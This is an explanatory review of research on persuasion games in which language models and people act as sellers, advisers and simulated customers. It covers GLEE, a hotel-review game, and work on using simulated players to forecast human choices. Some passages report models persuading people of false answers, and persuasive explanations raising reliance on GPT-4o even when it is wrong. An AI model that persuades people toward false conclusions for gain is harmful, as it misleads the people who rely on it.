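People scored outside the models' range in every comparison, sometimes above it and sometimes below. They did better than every model at selling a product at a fixed price but worse at haggling over the price, so their lead in persuasion doesn't reflect a general advantage in commerce. If the points are percentage points of rounds, which fits how the paper reports its other measures, human sellers made about four more sales in a 20-round game than Gemini 1.5 Flash and about three more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model. The margin of error for people is 4.1 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

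The experiment had 3,405 human players across all the games, but far fewer played persuasion. The plan was to collect at least 450 persuasion games, counting both roles, and about 1,190 negotiation games. The paper's figures for a quiz at the end instead imply about 1,220 persuasion players and 485 negotiation players. Swapping these two figures makes them closely match the plan. The most likely number for persuasion is therefore about 485, and the 18 percent quiz failure rate reported for persuasion probably belongs to negotiation. The number of different people may be lower still, because players could play the same kind of game again after 12 hours.

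Players received $6 an hour plus a performance bonus that averaged another $6 an hour. The games were short, so the total of $2,245 comes to about 66 cents per player. The instructions for one persuasion game listed an average bonus of 5 cents.

Even a bonus that small could matter, because GLEE's persuasion instructions leave the seller's payoff mostly implicit. Human participants also read a line promising a bonus based on their performance, which suggests that the goal is to make sales. GLEE's sample prompt for models has no such line, so some of the models may have been giving honest advice while people were trying to sell. This could easily be tested by running the models again with that line added.

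The choice of buyer also complicates the comparison. Human sellers faced only Gemini 1.5 Flash, while model sellers faced all thirteen models. Gemini 1.5 Flash earned less as a buyer than any of the other twelve, so it was either buying too many bad products or turning down too many good ones. The statistical adjustment accounts for a buyer that is easier or harder for everyone to sell to, but not for one that is especially easy for humans to sell to. Models can do unusually well against a particular opponent. In bargaining, no model did better against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Mistral Large, which ranked 11th of 13 overall in the same role.

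It's also unclear whether people made their extra sales by earning trust or by bluffing well. Shapira and colleagues report only human sellers' earnings, not the shares of good and bad products they sold. They released the data, so another researcher could calculate both shares and compare people with model sellers that faced the same buyer in the same versions of the game. This comparison would also address the problem of the buyer.

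All thirteen models date from early 2025 or earlier. Even o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored only 3.4. GLEE therefore shows that people outsold the models of that period in the persuasion game, under instructions that may have favored people. It doesn't show how people would compare with the models of late 2026.

### Persuasion in free conversation

Outside these games, researchers usually measure persuasion by whether someone changes an answer or an opinion after a conversation. Models do much better by this measure. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) describes language models as outperforming people in head-to-head comparisons. In one experiment it cites, by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), models were more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade. The persuaders argued for true answers in some cases and false ones in others, so the result doesn't depend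 only on arguing for the truth.

Other evidence is less one-sided. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) cites a debate experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent (Salvi et al., 2025). It also cites work in which models were as persuasive as people, and the result depended on the content, structure and style of the messages (Hölbling et al., 2025). Overall, models seem at least as persuasive as people, and sometimes more so.

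Length may account for part of the models' advantage. Marusich and colleagues note that asking a model for a different persuasive style also changes how much it writes, and that limiting length can make the model less persuasive. A model can write several well-organized paragraphs in seconds, much faster than a person typing in a chat window. The ability to write more would give no advantage in the hotel game, where the sender only picks one of seven existing reviews. It may not help much in GLEE either, where buyers chose less accurately after free text than after simple recommendations.

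Persuasion can also succeed without improving the listener's decisions. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67 to 76 percent of the test cases. The style of explanation did not significantly affect people's accuracy, but explanations led people to follow GPT-4o more often, whether it was right or wrong.

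This happened even though participants learned after each of 20 decisions whether they had been right, much like buyers in GLEE. A seller would gain from this reliance. But GPT-4o had no stake in the participants' choices, and they had no reason to suspect it of exaggerating. People might react differently to the same polished explanation if they knew the sender earned money from every sale.

### What models and people write

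Poungpeth and colleagues compared the persuasive techniques that language models and people use when answering ordinary requests for information or advice. They took 40 questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated subjects. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered these questions in simulated conversations, with a language model also playing the user. The human answers were 372 of the most upvoted replies to the same posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled the persuasive techniques in both sets of answers, using a list of 40.

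Almost every model turn contained at least one technique (7,654 of 7,657), compared with 63 percent of the human replies. Logical appeals appeared in 69 percent of model turns and 23 percent of human replies. Models also did more framing (presenting a subject from a particular angle), cited more evidence and gave more encouragement. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience, and they sometimes used threats, which the models never did.

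In a game, these habits might produce messages like the ones below. The wording is invented, and both messages are for the same product.

| Sender | Message |
|---|---|
| Typical of a model | "This product performs well on the features most buyers care about. Given the price and your chances of getting a good one, it is a reasonable choice." |
| Typical of a person | "I bought the cheap one last year and regretted it for months. Don't make my mistake." |

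The model's message gives the buyer reasons, while the person's message appeals to fear and gives the buyer someone to identify with. The buyer can't check anything in either message before paying, so in theory both are cheap talk.

The real gap in technique is probably smaller than the measured one. A long answer has room for more techniques than a short comment, and a logical appeal may be just a clear explanation. In a forum where people ask for simple explanations, 82 percent of the models' turns contained a logical appeal, but few readers would call most of those turns attempts to persuade. Popular replies on Reddit also reflect what its users upvote, which may differ from how people write when they are selling something.

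The models' style changed much more with the subject than with whether the user was argumentative or emotional. In conversations about mental health, 53 percent of turns contained encouragement, compared with 20 percent overall. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned more than the other models toward logic and evidence, while Qwen3 leaned toward positive emotion and affirmation and came closest to the human mix.

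When Poungpeth and colleagues explicitly told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77 percent and framing rose by 18 percentage points, while prompts for the user to reflect fell by nearly 18 points, to about 4 percent. A game prompt that tells a model to maximize sales might have a similar effect. If so, samples of everyday conversation would be a poor guide to how the model writes as a seller.

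Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that models' preference for logic and evidence may help explain why they persuade people so well. Marusich and colleagues cite some support for this. Messages that a model wrote to appeal to emotion seem less persuasive than logical ones. But the Reddit comparison counts techniques without measuring whether they changed anyone's mind. Researchers could test the explanation by having people and models argue the same case in both styles and checking whether the models' lead disappears when everyone uses the same style.

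### Why winning an argument may not help in a repeated game

A good argument can win a single conversation even if the listener later discovers it was false, but in a repeated game the seller still has to deal with the buyer after that discovery. In the earlier example, where a third of products are good, the seller loses 1/3 of a sale overall from a successful lie if the buyer then ignores the seller for four rounds.

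Two sellers both recommend a bad product. The eloquent one convinces the buyer 90 percent of the time and the clumsy one 50 percent of the time. In a one-off contest, the eloquent seller does better. In the repeated game, each successful lie causes a net loss of 1/3 of a sale, so the eloquent seller loses an average of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 sales per attempt and the clumsy one loses 0.17. Skill at arguing increases the loss from lying here because it fools more buyers. If the buyer stayed away for only two rounds, each successful lie would bring a net gain of 1/3 of a sale, and the eloquent seller would again do better.

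A good sender in a repeated game must judge when an exaggeration is worth the lost trust. Conversation experiments rarely test this skill, because they score the persuader on whether the listener's answer or opinion changed. GLEE's sellers needed it when they faced the same buyer for 20 rounds. People could therefore be better sellers in GLEE's persuasion game even if models are better debaters. GLEE's human sellers may also have done better because they knew they were playing for a bonus.

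A direct test would give people and current language models the same sender role, instructions and incentives, and randomly assign human receivers to them. The hotel game suits this test well because every sender chooses from the same reviews, so a model gains nothing from writing faster or at greater length. Raifer and colleagues came close to this test with a different kind of program. Their planning expert sold people about as many hotels as the human senders had in the earlier experiment by Apel and colleagues. Greedy, which always sends the best review, sold more than either, so a new experiment should include it to show whether a language model that outsells people also outsells this simple rule.

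The experiment should also use mostly bad hotels, so that receivers have a good reason to stay home unless the sender has earned their trust. It should record sales of good and bad hotels separately. If the model sells more of both, it is probably just applying more pressure. If it sells more good hotels and no more bad ones, receivers have learned that its recommendations are worth following.

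## Can language-model receivers predict what people will choose?

Language-model receivers can predict people's choices to some extent. In the hotel game, a statistical model trained only on simulated customers correctly forecast 79.1 percent of real people's choices, compared with about 77.7 percent for the same kind of model trained on data from 110 real people. But only one of the five language models in the study produced data that good, and the forecasts came with less reliable probabilities.

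Both figures come from *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, which Shapira and colleagues first posted in 2024, revised in 2025 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026. They tested simulated players because collecting human choices requires building an app, protecting people's privacy, and dealing with players who stop paying attention. Simulated players could replace human players and avoid this work if their choices carry the same information.

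### How the models played the customer

Shapira and colleagues kept the app's hotels, scoring and six scripted experts, but replaced the human players with language models. They used Google's Chat-Bison and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B, and Meta's Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B, all from 2023 or 2024. Each simulated player played two games against each expert, or only one if it reached the target score in the first.

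The models got nearly the same instructions as people did. This is a shortened and reworded version of the prompt, with an invented review:

> Behave like a person to whom the hotel's price is important. You are planning a trip. Over ten rounds, a travel agent will show you reviews of ten hotels, one at a time. Each time, you can book the hotel or stay home. Be careful, because travel agents have their own reasons for wanting you to book. Try to go to the good hotels and avoid the bad ones. Your agent is David, and you need 10 points to win. This is round 1, and you have 0 points. David shows you this review: "Good location, small bathroom." Choose "Go" or "Don't Go."

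After each answer, the program shows the model whether the hotel was good and then the next review, so the model can use the whole history of the game.

A language-model receiver doesn't always choose sensibly. In the sample conversation that Shapira and colleagues published, the first review complains of faulty door keys, a dark bathroom and no running water. The simulated customer still answers "Go" and earns nothing. It needed 10 points from ten rounds to win, so after this first round it could no longer do so.

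The first line of the prompt is a persona prompt, an added instruction about what kind of person to behave like. There were eight:

| Persona | The model must behave like someone who... |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | is optimistic |
| Pessimistic | is pessimistic |
| Price | cares about the price |
| Facilities | values the hotel's facilities |
| Room | wants a good room |
| Location | cares about the location |
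| Staff | cares how the staff will treat them |
| Sanitary | cares about cleanliness |

In a test with Chat-Bison, Shapira and colleagues needed fewer simulated players to reach a given accuracy when they used a mixture of personas than when they used none. The reduction was larger at higher levels of accuracy. This is probably because copies of one model with the same prompt make very similar choices, so adding more copies provides little new information. Personas with different priorities, such as location or staff, react differently to the same review, which gives the forecasting model more to learn from.

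The personas differ much more in taste than in strategy. None of them makes the customer more suspicious of the agent or quicker to forgive a lie, except perhaps the pessimist. Taste doesn't affect the payoff, because whether a hotel counts as good depends only on its average score. The personas still improved prediction, probably because six of them match review features that the forecasting model uses.

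### The forecasting test

The language model doesn't forecast anyone's choices in the main test. It only supplies examples to a choice predictor, a separate and much smaller statistical model. The procedure is as follows:

1. A language model plays many games as the customer.
2. A program turns each round into a list of features. Some describe the review, such as whether it praises the staff, and others describe the game so far.
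3. The choice predictor learns from these examples which features go with "Go" and which with "Don't Go".
4. The predictor then follows a real person's game. In each round, it uses the review and that person's earlier rounds to forecast the next choice.

Shapira and colleagues drew 100 of the 210 people at random for the test and used data from the other 110 as the human training data for comparison. They repeated this 50 times. They calculated accuracy separately for each person against each expert, then averaged the results, so that people who played longer would not count more.

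All four kinds of predictor they tried did better with enough simulated data from Qwen-2-72B than with the human data. The results below use the most accurate one, an LSTM, which is a kind of recurrent neural network.

| Source of training data | 64 players | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-72B | 77.1% | 77.7% | 78.2% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.1% | 76.7% | 77.2% | 77.3% | – |
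| Chat-Bison | 73.7% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.8% | 75.5% | 75.4% | 75.7% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.0% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Sentiment baseline | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.6% |

(The sentiment baseline is a simulated customer with no memory, explained below. Shapira and colleagues left some cells empty because of the cost of generating players.)

People chose to go about 58 percent of the time, so always predicting "Go" would be about 58 percent accurate. Training on data from 110 people gave about 77.7 percent accuracy. Training on 256 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B matched that, which is a little more than two simulated players for each real one. Training on 512 simulated players gave higher accuracy.

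The final advantage of 1.4 percentage points means one more correct forecast in about every 70 choices. The gain is small, but the predictor needed no human choices to reach it. A simulated Gemini player cost about 50 cents, and simulating 512 Qwen players would take under three days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

The human sample in this comparison was small, though, and more people would probably have raised the human figure. Shapira and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B, which never got above 75.8 percent, did better than training on 16 people. Going from 16 people to 110 therefore added at least almost two points, or over 0.6 points per doubling. Each doubling of the Qwen players added only about a third of a point. If the human figure kept rising at the same rate, four or five hundred people would match 4,096 Qwen players. This is a rough guess because the rate would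 probably slow, but the study doesn't show that simulated data beat human data in general.

The choice of language model matters more than the number of players. Sixty-four players simulated by Qwen-2-72B were more useful than 4,096 simulated by Chat-Bison. With the two Llama models, adding players didn't help at all, which suggests those models differ from people in ways more data can't correct. Llama-3-70B is almost as large as Qwen-2-72B, so size doesn't explain the difference between them.

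Shapira and colleagues know that Qwen-2-72B was the best of the five models because they tested the forecasts on people. A researcher without human data could have picked Llama-3-70B without knowing that its players were less useful.

The Chat-Bison results also deserve some caution. With 4,096 players, Shapira and colleagues reported 77.4 percent in an earlier version of the paper and 76.0 percent in the journal. The other rows are the same in both versions. The comparison of personas covers accuracies of up to 77.5 percent, which fits the earlier Chat-Bison figures but not the published ones. The benefit of personas may well be real, but the evidence for it comes from the one model whose results changed.

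### A customer with no memory

A good review makes people more likely to book, so a predictor could get many choices right from the review alone, without modeling trust or strategy. To find out how many, Shapira and colleagues built a simulated customer that reacts only to the current review. They call it the sentiment baseline.

The researchers asked Qwen-2-72B to rate each review from 1 to 100, where 80 is the minimum for a hotel worth staying in. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so they used the probability of each rating instead of a single answer. If the model gives a 40 percent probability to an answer starting with 8, the review has a 40 percent chance of a score between 8 and 9. The simulated customer draws a score from these probabilities and books the hotel if the score is above the threshold.

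This customer never learns that an agent is dishonest, and will believe a glowing review even after nine in a row have misled it. A predictor trained on its choices was still right about 76.6 percent of the time. Adding more players made almost no difference, because their choices only give a more precise estimate of the same fixed rule.

Qwen-2-72B's full players beat this baseline by 2.5 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's beat it by less than a point. The other three models, playing the whole game with a memory, did worse than the baseline, which used Qwen's ratings of the reviews.

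Shapira and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage to what they call economic understanding, since its players can learn from past rounds and punish an agent who misled them. That's probably part of the explanation, but the full players also differ from the baseline in other ways. The baseline always books above the same score, while a language model playing the customer might accept lower scores or require higher ones, and the personas make its cutoff vary. A fairer test would give the baseline the same personas, or have Qwen play the full game without seeing the earlier rounds.

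#### Results for each expert

Forecast accuracy depended a lot on which expert the person faced. It was highest for people facing Honest, at about 85 or 86 percent, and lowest for those facing Choice-based Adaptive, in the low seventies. This is probably because a person facing Honest can learn a clear rule and stick to it, whereas Choice-based Adaptive ignores the hotel's quality, so its reviews are little help in deciding whether to book.

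Qwen-2-72B's simulated players were more useful than 32 real people for predicting people's choices against every expert, and more useful than 110 real people against most experts. One of their clearest successes was with Greedy, the expert that sold the most hotels.

The sentiment baseline did best only against Honest, where it beat both Qwen's players and the predictor trained on people. Someone who trusts Honest only has to tell praise from complaint, which is what the baseline does. Memory doesn't help much here, because Honest never gives anyone a reason for distrust.

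It's less clear why training on data from real people should do worse than the baseline here. The predictor may have learned to predict distrust from games against the other five experts, then wrongly predicted it for Honest. Shapira and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each expert, using only Qwen's games against that expert. These predictors did worse than the general one for all six experts, including Honest. So either the games against other experts do no harm, or the benefit of the extra data outweighs the harm.

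### How reliable are the probabilities?

For each choice between "Go" and "Don't Go", a predictor gives a probability, such as a 90 percent chance that the customer will book. Accuracy measures only whether that probability falls on the correct side of 50 percent, so a predictor can be accurate and still give misleading probabilities.

Calibration error measures this. It is the average gap between the probabilities a predictor states and how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a predictor makes 100 forecasts:

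| Forecasts | Stated chance of booking | Share who booked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 50 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts, is 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.05. The predictor forecasts "Go" every time and is right in 70 cases. If its 90 percent forecasts had been 80 percent, its calibration error would have been zero, but it would still have been right in 70 cases.

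The difference matters when forecasting total sales. The stated probabilities in the table add up to 75 expected bookings, but there were only 70. The difference also matters when another program uses the probabilities as input, since its results will include the error.

For all five language models, even Qwen-2-72B, a predictor trained on 1,024 simulated players had a higher calibration error than one trained on 110 people. The models whose data gave more accurate forecasts also gave better-calibrated ones.

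Shapira and colleagues explain this as a side effect of learning from one population and forecasting another. A large amount of simulated data teaches the predictor general patterns but also contains regularities that real behavior lacks. For example, suppose nearly every simulated customer stays home after an agent has fooled them twice, while only 70 percent of people do. The predictor will assign a probability close to 100 percent to a real person staying home after being fooled twice. It will usually be right, so its accuracy won't suffer much, but its confidence will be far too high.

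Adding human data largely solves the problem. When Shapira and colleagues trained a predictor on data from both the 110 people and Qwen's simulated players, accuracy rose to about 79.5 percent, and calibration was better than with either source alone. Simulated players worsen calibration on their own, but they may improve it here because 110 people are few enough for a predictor to mistake some of their quirks for general rules. Adding simulated players would make such mistakes less likely, and the human data would keep the predicted probabilities realistic.

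A researcher with only a few human games could also leave them out of the training and use them to correct the probabilities afterward. In the example above, the researcher would lower a predicted 90 percent to 80 percent. Both uses require some human data, and Shapira and colleagues suggest choosing between them based on whether accuracy or calibration matters more.

### Which resemblance to people matters?

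To find out what made some simulated players more useful than others, Shapira and colleagues measured two ways in which they could resemble people.

One is how they react to the wording of a review. Shapira and colleagues sorted the reviews into five groups by score, from 6.8 or lower to 9.2 or higher, and calculated how often players booked in each group. The other is how they react to past rounds. For this, they sorted the decisions into 21 groups according to whether the player had gone to the hotel in each of the last two rounds and whether that had been the right choice. One group, for example, contains decisions made just after going to a bad hotel, when the player had correctly stayed home the round before. (The first two rounds of a game have their own groups because there is less history.)

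They then compared each model's booking rates with people's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Models that reacted to past rounds more like people produced data that gave more accurate forecasts, but models that reacted to the wording of reviews more like people were slightly less useful.

Most of what can be predicted about people's choices in Shapira and colleagues' game comes from the review itself. Always forecasting "Go" is right about 58 percent of the time. The sentiment baseline, which doesn't use the game's history, raises this to 76.6 percent, and Qwen's full players raise it to 79.1. These accuracy figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the game is mainly about strategy and that its history is the dominant factor.

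The two findings are compatible. All the models resembled people closely in their reactions to reviews, with similarities of about 0.97 or more, so these reactions couldn't explain much of the difference between the models. The models varied more in their reactions to past rounds. A model that couldn't tell praise from complaint would surely produce useless data, but the study included no such model. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only a narrow range of fairly good models.

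The trend also rests on only seven cases: the five language models, the sentiment baseline and a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training on human games. With so few, one or two unusual models can create or hide a trend. The models also differ in many other ways, such as size and training data, and any of these could explain the trend instead.

Cosine similarity can also be high when a model predicts people's choices poorly. Suppose people book 80 percent of the time after a good experience and 40 percent after a bad one. A simulated player that ignores its experience and books 60 percent of the time in both cases still has a similarity of 0.95. One that books 40 and 20 percent of the time has a similarity of 1, although it books half as often as people do. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore be important.

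Changing how much history a model can see, while keeping everything else the same, gives better evidence than comparing different models. Shapira and colleagues did this with the specially trained Llama, and its data became less useful when it could see only the last one or two rounds. This supports the view that history matters.

### Does it work in another game?

The hotel game has fixed reviews and scripted senders. To see whether the method works without them, Shapira and colleagues tested it on GLEE, where the sender writes its own messages. They used the 90 versions of the persuasion game in which messages are free text and the same buyer plays all 20 rounds. People had played the buyer in 18 of these versions.

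Researchers trained predictors on up to 3,150 games between language models, 35 for each version, and tested them on 90 games with human buyers. For comparison, they trained other predictors on 72 of the human games and tested them on the remaining 18, rotating the groups so that each game was in the test set once.

Buyers in GLEE bought 11.8 times for every time they refused, so accuracy is almost useless here. A predictor that always forecasts a purchase would be right 92 percent of the time without distinguishing purchases from refusals. Shapira and colleagues therefore used AUC, the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability of buying to a randomly chosen purchase than to a randomly chosen refusal. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

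Predictors trained on 1,024 simulated games did better than those trained on the 72 human games when given the last four, six or eight rounds. This held for a standard decision-tree method and for TabSTAR, a newer model for tables that contain text. TabSTAR did better than the decision-tree method. Shapira and colleagues report no such advantage with only two rounds of history.

This is encouraging, since the senders, the messages and the product were all different. But the forecasts weren't very good. No AUC was much above 0.73, so even the best predictor would rank a refusal above a purchase in about a quarter of pairs. The test is also small. Ninety games of 20 rounds contain 1,800 decisions, and at 11.8 purchases per refusal, only about 140 are refusals. The human training games contained even fewer refusals, so a predictor trained on them is easy to beat.

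Shapira and colleagues chose 1,024 because that was the number at which simulated games overtook human ones in this test. Another game might require more, or simulated data might never match human data. The simulated games also covered all 90 versions, while the human games covered only 18, so some of the advantage could come from variety rather than the number of games.

### Predicting a choice without choosing like a person

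The study's results show that a language model whose data predict people's choices well does not necessarily behave like a person.

Against the six experts, four of the models booked at rates similar to people's. The exception, Chat-Bison, was much easier to manipulate and booked more often. Llama-3-8B's booking rate was closer to people's than Chat-Bison's was, but its data gave the worst forecasts, about four points below Chat-Bison's.

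A model can book as often as people do but in the wrong rounds, so matching their average isn't enough. A model that books too often can still help train a predictor if praise for the staff or a recent disappointment shifts its choices in the same direction as people's. In the 2024 version, which used only Chat-Bison, Shapira and colleagues corrected for the excess bookings by giving decisions not to book as much total weight as decisions to book.

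A model may also contain more information about how people choose than its own play shows. When Shapira and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to forecast a real person's next choice, instead of playing the customer itself, it was right 74.7 percent of the time. The predictor trained on its simulated games was right about 72 percent of the time.

Another advantage of the choice predictor is that it receives the real person's choices from every earlier round. If it wrongly forecasts that someone will book, it can use the refusal to predict the next choice. A language model that plays all ten rounds alone gets no such corrections, so an early choice that a person wouldn't have made affects every later round. A predictor can therefore get 79 percent of individual choices right even if the simulated games as a whole look quite different from human ones.

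Outside persuasion games, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two lives they would prefer, using pairs of life stories that differed in income, longevity, working conditions and the like. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

A model can match people's choices more often than other people do just by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer life A to life B. A model that always picks A will match a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen people will agree only if both pick A or both pick B, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. But a thousand simulated participants of this kind would all choose A, so they would fail to represent the roughly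 300 in a thousand people who would choose B.

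## Can simulated participants be made more like people?

A small amount of human data can make a poor simulated participant useful. Of the five language models in the hotel study, Llama-3-8B produced the least useful simulated customers. After extra training on the choices of 110 people, it produced more useful ones than any of the unmodified models. Researchers have also tried simple hand-written rules, formulas from cognitive science, and training on a large collection of psychology experiments. These methods often improve predictions, but a simulated participant can become more useful without behaving more like a person.

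### Fine-tuning on human games

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of examples of the behavior you want. Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on games played by 110 people. They used the model to predict a real person's next choice directly, and also to play a simulated customer in games that they used to train a choice predictor.

| How they used the 110 people's games | Accuracy on other people |
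|---|---|
| Trained the choice predictor on them | 77.7% |
| Trained it on them plus Qwen-2-72B's simulated players | 79.5% |
| Fine-tuned Llama and used it as a direct predictor | 79.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama and trained the choice predictor on its simulated players | 80.1% |
| Did the same, but added the human games to the training data | 80.1% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama's figures were 74.7 percent as a direct predictor and about 72 percent as a simulated customer, so fine-tuning helped the simulated customer more.

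The choice predictor scores 77.7 percent when it learns directly from the 110 people and 80.1 percent when it learns from Llama's imitation of them. One likely reason is that Llama was already trained on a lot of text, so it needs fewer examples to learn how people react to a review. Llama can also play far more games than the 110 people did, which gives the choice predictor many more combinations of reviews and past rounds to learn from.

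The last row of the table shows a method that Shapira and colleagues call Double Use of human data for Augmented Learning (DUAL). It uses the human games first to adjust the language model and then as ordinary training examples. This didn't change the accuracy, but it cut the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.08. As with the unmodified models, adding human games probably made the predictor less overconfident. Since the researcher already has those games, the improvement takes little extra work.

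#### Shortening the model's memory

In the shortened-memory test from the last section, Llama's games became less useful when it could see only the last one or two rounds during both fine-tuning and play. Shapira and colleagues chose Llama, their weakest model, because they expected a small model to rely more on the history and less on general knowledge.

Two rounds of memory aren't enough, probably because the Greedy, Honest and Ambiguous experts all send the best review for a good hotel, so a customer can't tell them apart until a bad hotel comes up. About half the hotels are good, so the last two were both good about a quarter of the time. A customer who remembers the whole game will almost always have seen a bad hotel by round ten, but one who remembers only two rounds will have forgotten a lie from round three by round six.

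The experiment shortened the memory during both fine-tuning and play, so it can't show whether the model learned to play worse or just lacked information while playing. Fine-tuning on full games and hiding the history only during play would distinguish these explanations.

### A receiver built from simple rules

The fine-tuned model was trained and tested with the same six experts, but a booking website also has to predict how customers will respond to a new seller. In their paper on the app, Shapira and colleagues trained choice predictors on data from the 210 people who met the first group of experts and tested the predictors on the 35 people who met the second. In a smaller comparison to measure the effect of changing the experts, a predictor trained on 34 people was 81.8 percent accurate when those people had met the same experts as the person whose choices it predicted, and 80.2 percent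 when they had met the other group.

To prepare the predictor for unfamiliar experts, Shapira and colleagues added simulated receivers that play against experts drawn at random from all 1,179 possible rules. Calling a language model for every decision would have cost too much, so they wrote a program that picks one of four rules in each round:

- **Trust:** go if the reviews in the last few rounds matched the quality of the hotels. The number of rounds varies from one simulated receiver to another.
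- **Text:** go if a language model's estimate of the review's score is at least 8.
- **Chance:** choose at random.
- **Right answer:** go if the hotel is good, and stay home if it is bad.

The first three rules start with a probability of 1/3 each, and the right answer starts at zero. After each round, the program updates the probability of each of the first three rules:

new probability = old probability × (1 − γ)

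It draws a separate γ for each rule, between −η/10 and η, where η is the receiver's rate of improvement. The right answer gets the remaining probability. Because γ is usually positive, the right answer becomes more likely over time, but an occasional negative value allows for a setback.

In three rounds against Greedy with η = 0.2, the values of γ for trust, text and chance are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15 after round 1; 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20 after round 2; and −0.02, 0.08 and 0.10 after round 3.

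| | Trust | Text | Chance | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Round 2 | 30.0% | 31.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| Round 3 | 28.8% | 28.5% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| After round 3 | 29.4% | 26.2% | 20.4% | 24.0% |

Suppose the program picks the text rule in round 1. The review sounds like a 9, so the receiver goes, but the hotel is bad. In round 2, the program picks the chance rule, and the receiver happens to stay home. In round 3, the program picks the trust rule and looks back two rounds. The glowing review in round 1 didn't match the bad hotel, so the receiver stays home again.

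The trust rule, as the paper describes it, ignores the current review. Honest's reviews nearly always match the hotels, so a receiver following this rule would still go to the hotel when Honest sends a review about a broken lock and no hot water, though a real customer would stay home.

The receiver also learns very slowly. The best setting, η = 0.01, raises the probability of the right answer by less than half a percentage point per round, to about 4 percent by the end of a game. According to the paper's text, the probabilities then reset for the next game. A diagram caption implies that they reset only when a new expert arrives, in which case the probability of the right answer could reach about 36 percent after ten games. Shapira and colleagues found that the simulation improved accuracy only when η was above zero, and they conclude that learning from experience is important, which is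 more plausible if the probabilities carry over between games.

#### Results with unfamiliar experts

These are the results for the LSTM, the kind of neural network that also did best in the study of simulated customers:

| Training data | All choices | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| People and simulated receivers | 83.6% | 60.8% |
| Simulated receivers only | 78.6% | – |

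Shapira and colleagues trained 15 copies of the network on human data, each with different random starting values, and called a choice hard if the copies disagreed about it. About 15 percent of choices were hard. An improvement of 7.1 points on 15 percent of choices adds about one point overall, so nearly all of the benefit came from the hard choices.

The 7.1-point gain partly reflects how the researchers selected the cases. They picked choices on which the human-trained network was unsure, so almost any other method had a good chance of beating it. Even a simple method that looks up how often people accepted the same review got 56.1 percent of these choices right. When other predictors determined which cases were hard, adding simulated receivers improved the network's accuracy by between 0.6 and 5.7 points. The one-point gain across all choices is the better summary because it doesn't depend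 on which cases were selected.

One point is a small gain, but the simulated receivers are almost free. In a separate test, adding one simulated receiver per person gave about 30 percent of the improvement that doubling the number of people would have. But simulated receivers can't replace people, since the network trained on them alone was only 1.2 points more accurate than the simple lookup method.

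The most useful simulation wasn't the most humanlike. Shapira and colleagues measured how closely each version's reactions to the previous two rounds correlated with people's. The correlation was 0.79 for a receiver that used only the text rule and the right answer, and 0.65 for the full mixture, yet the full mixture made better training data. Removing the chance rule reduced the benefit by about a tenth, even though random choices don't resemble people's at all. They suggest that the randomness makes the predictor more robust.

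### Putting a formula in the prompt

A persona prompt can describe a receiver as stubborn, but it doesn't specify how stubborn. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, which four Princeton researchers posted in June 2026, presents a method called Equation-to-Behavior Prompting that makes the degree precise by putting a formula for changing one's mind into the prompt.

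One of the formulas is Grether's α-β model. For a claim that is either true or false, it says:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When α and β both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. A receiver with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and one with α below 1 gives too little weight to their earlier belief. Another formula, affine distortion, takes a weighted average of the Bayesian answer and a reference belief, such as the starting belief. The researchers also used formulas for motivated reasoning and a preference for coherent stories.

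These differences can matter a lot to a sender. In the seller's game with a prior of 1/3 and v = 2, the seller recommends every good product and a share q of the bad ones, so a recommendation has a strength of 1/q. The buyer buys if the chance of a good product is at least 50 percent. Applying the formulas to this game gives:

| How the buyer updates | Belief after a recommendation at q = 0.5 | Highest q at which the buyer still buys | Rounds with a sale at that q |
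|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Under-reacts (β = 0.5) | 41% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Over-reacts (β = 2) | 67% | 0.71 | 80% |
| Halfway between Bayes' rule and the starting belief | 42% | 0.25 | 50% |

A seller who assumes that every buyer follows Bayes' rule will sell nothing to the buyers in the second and fourth rows.

#### Testing the prompts on criminal trials

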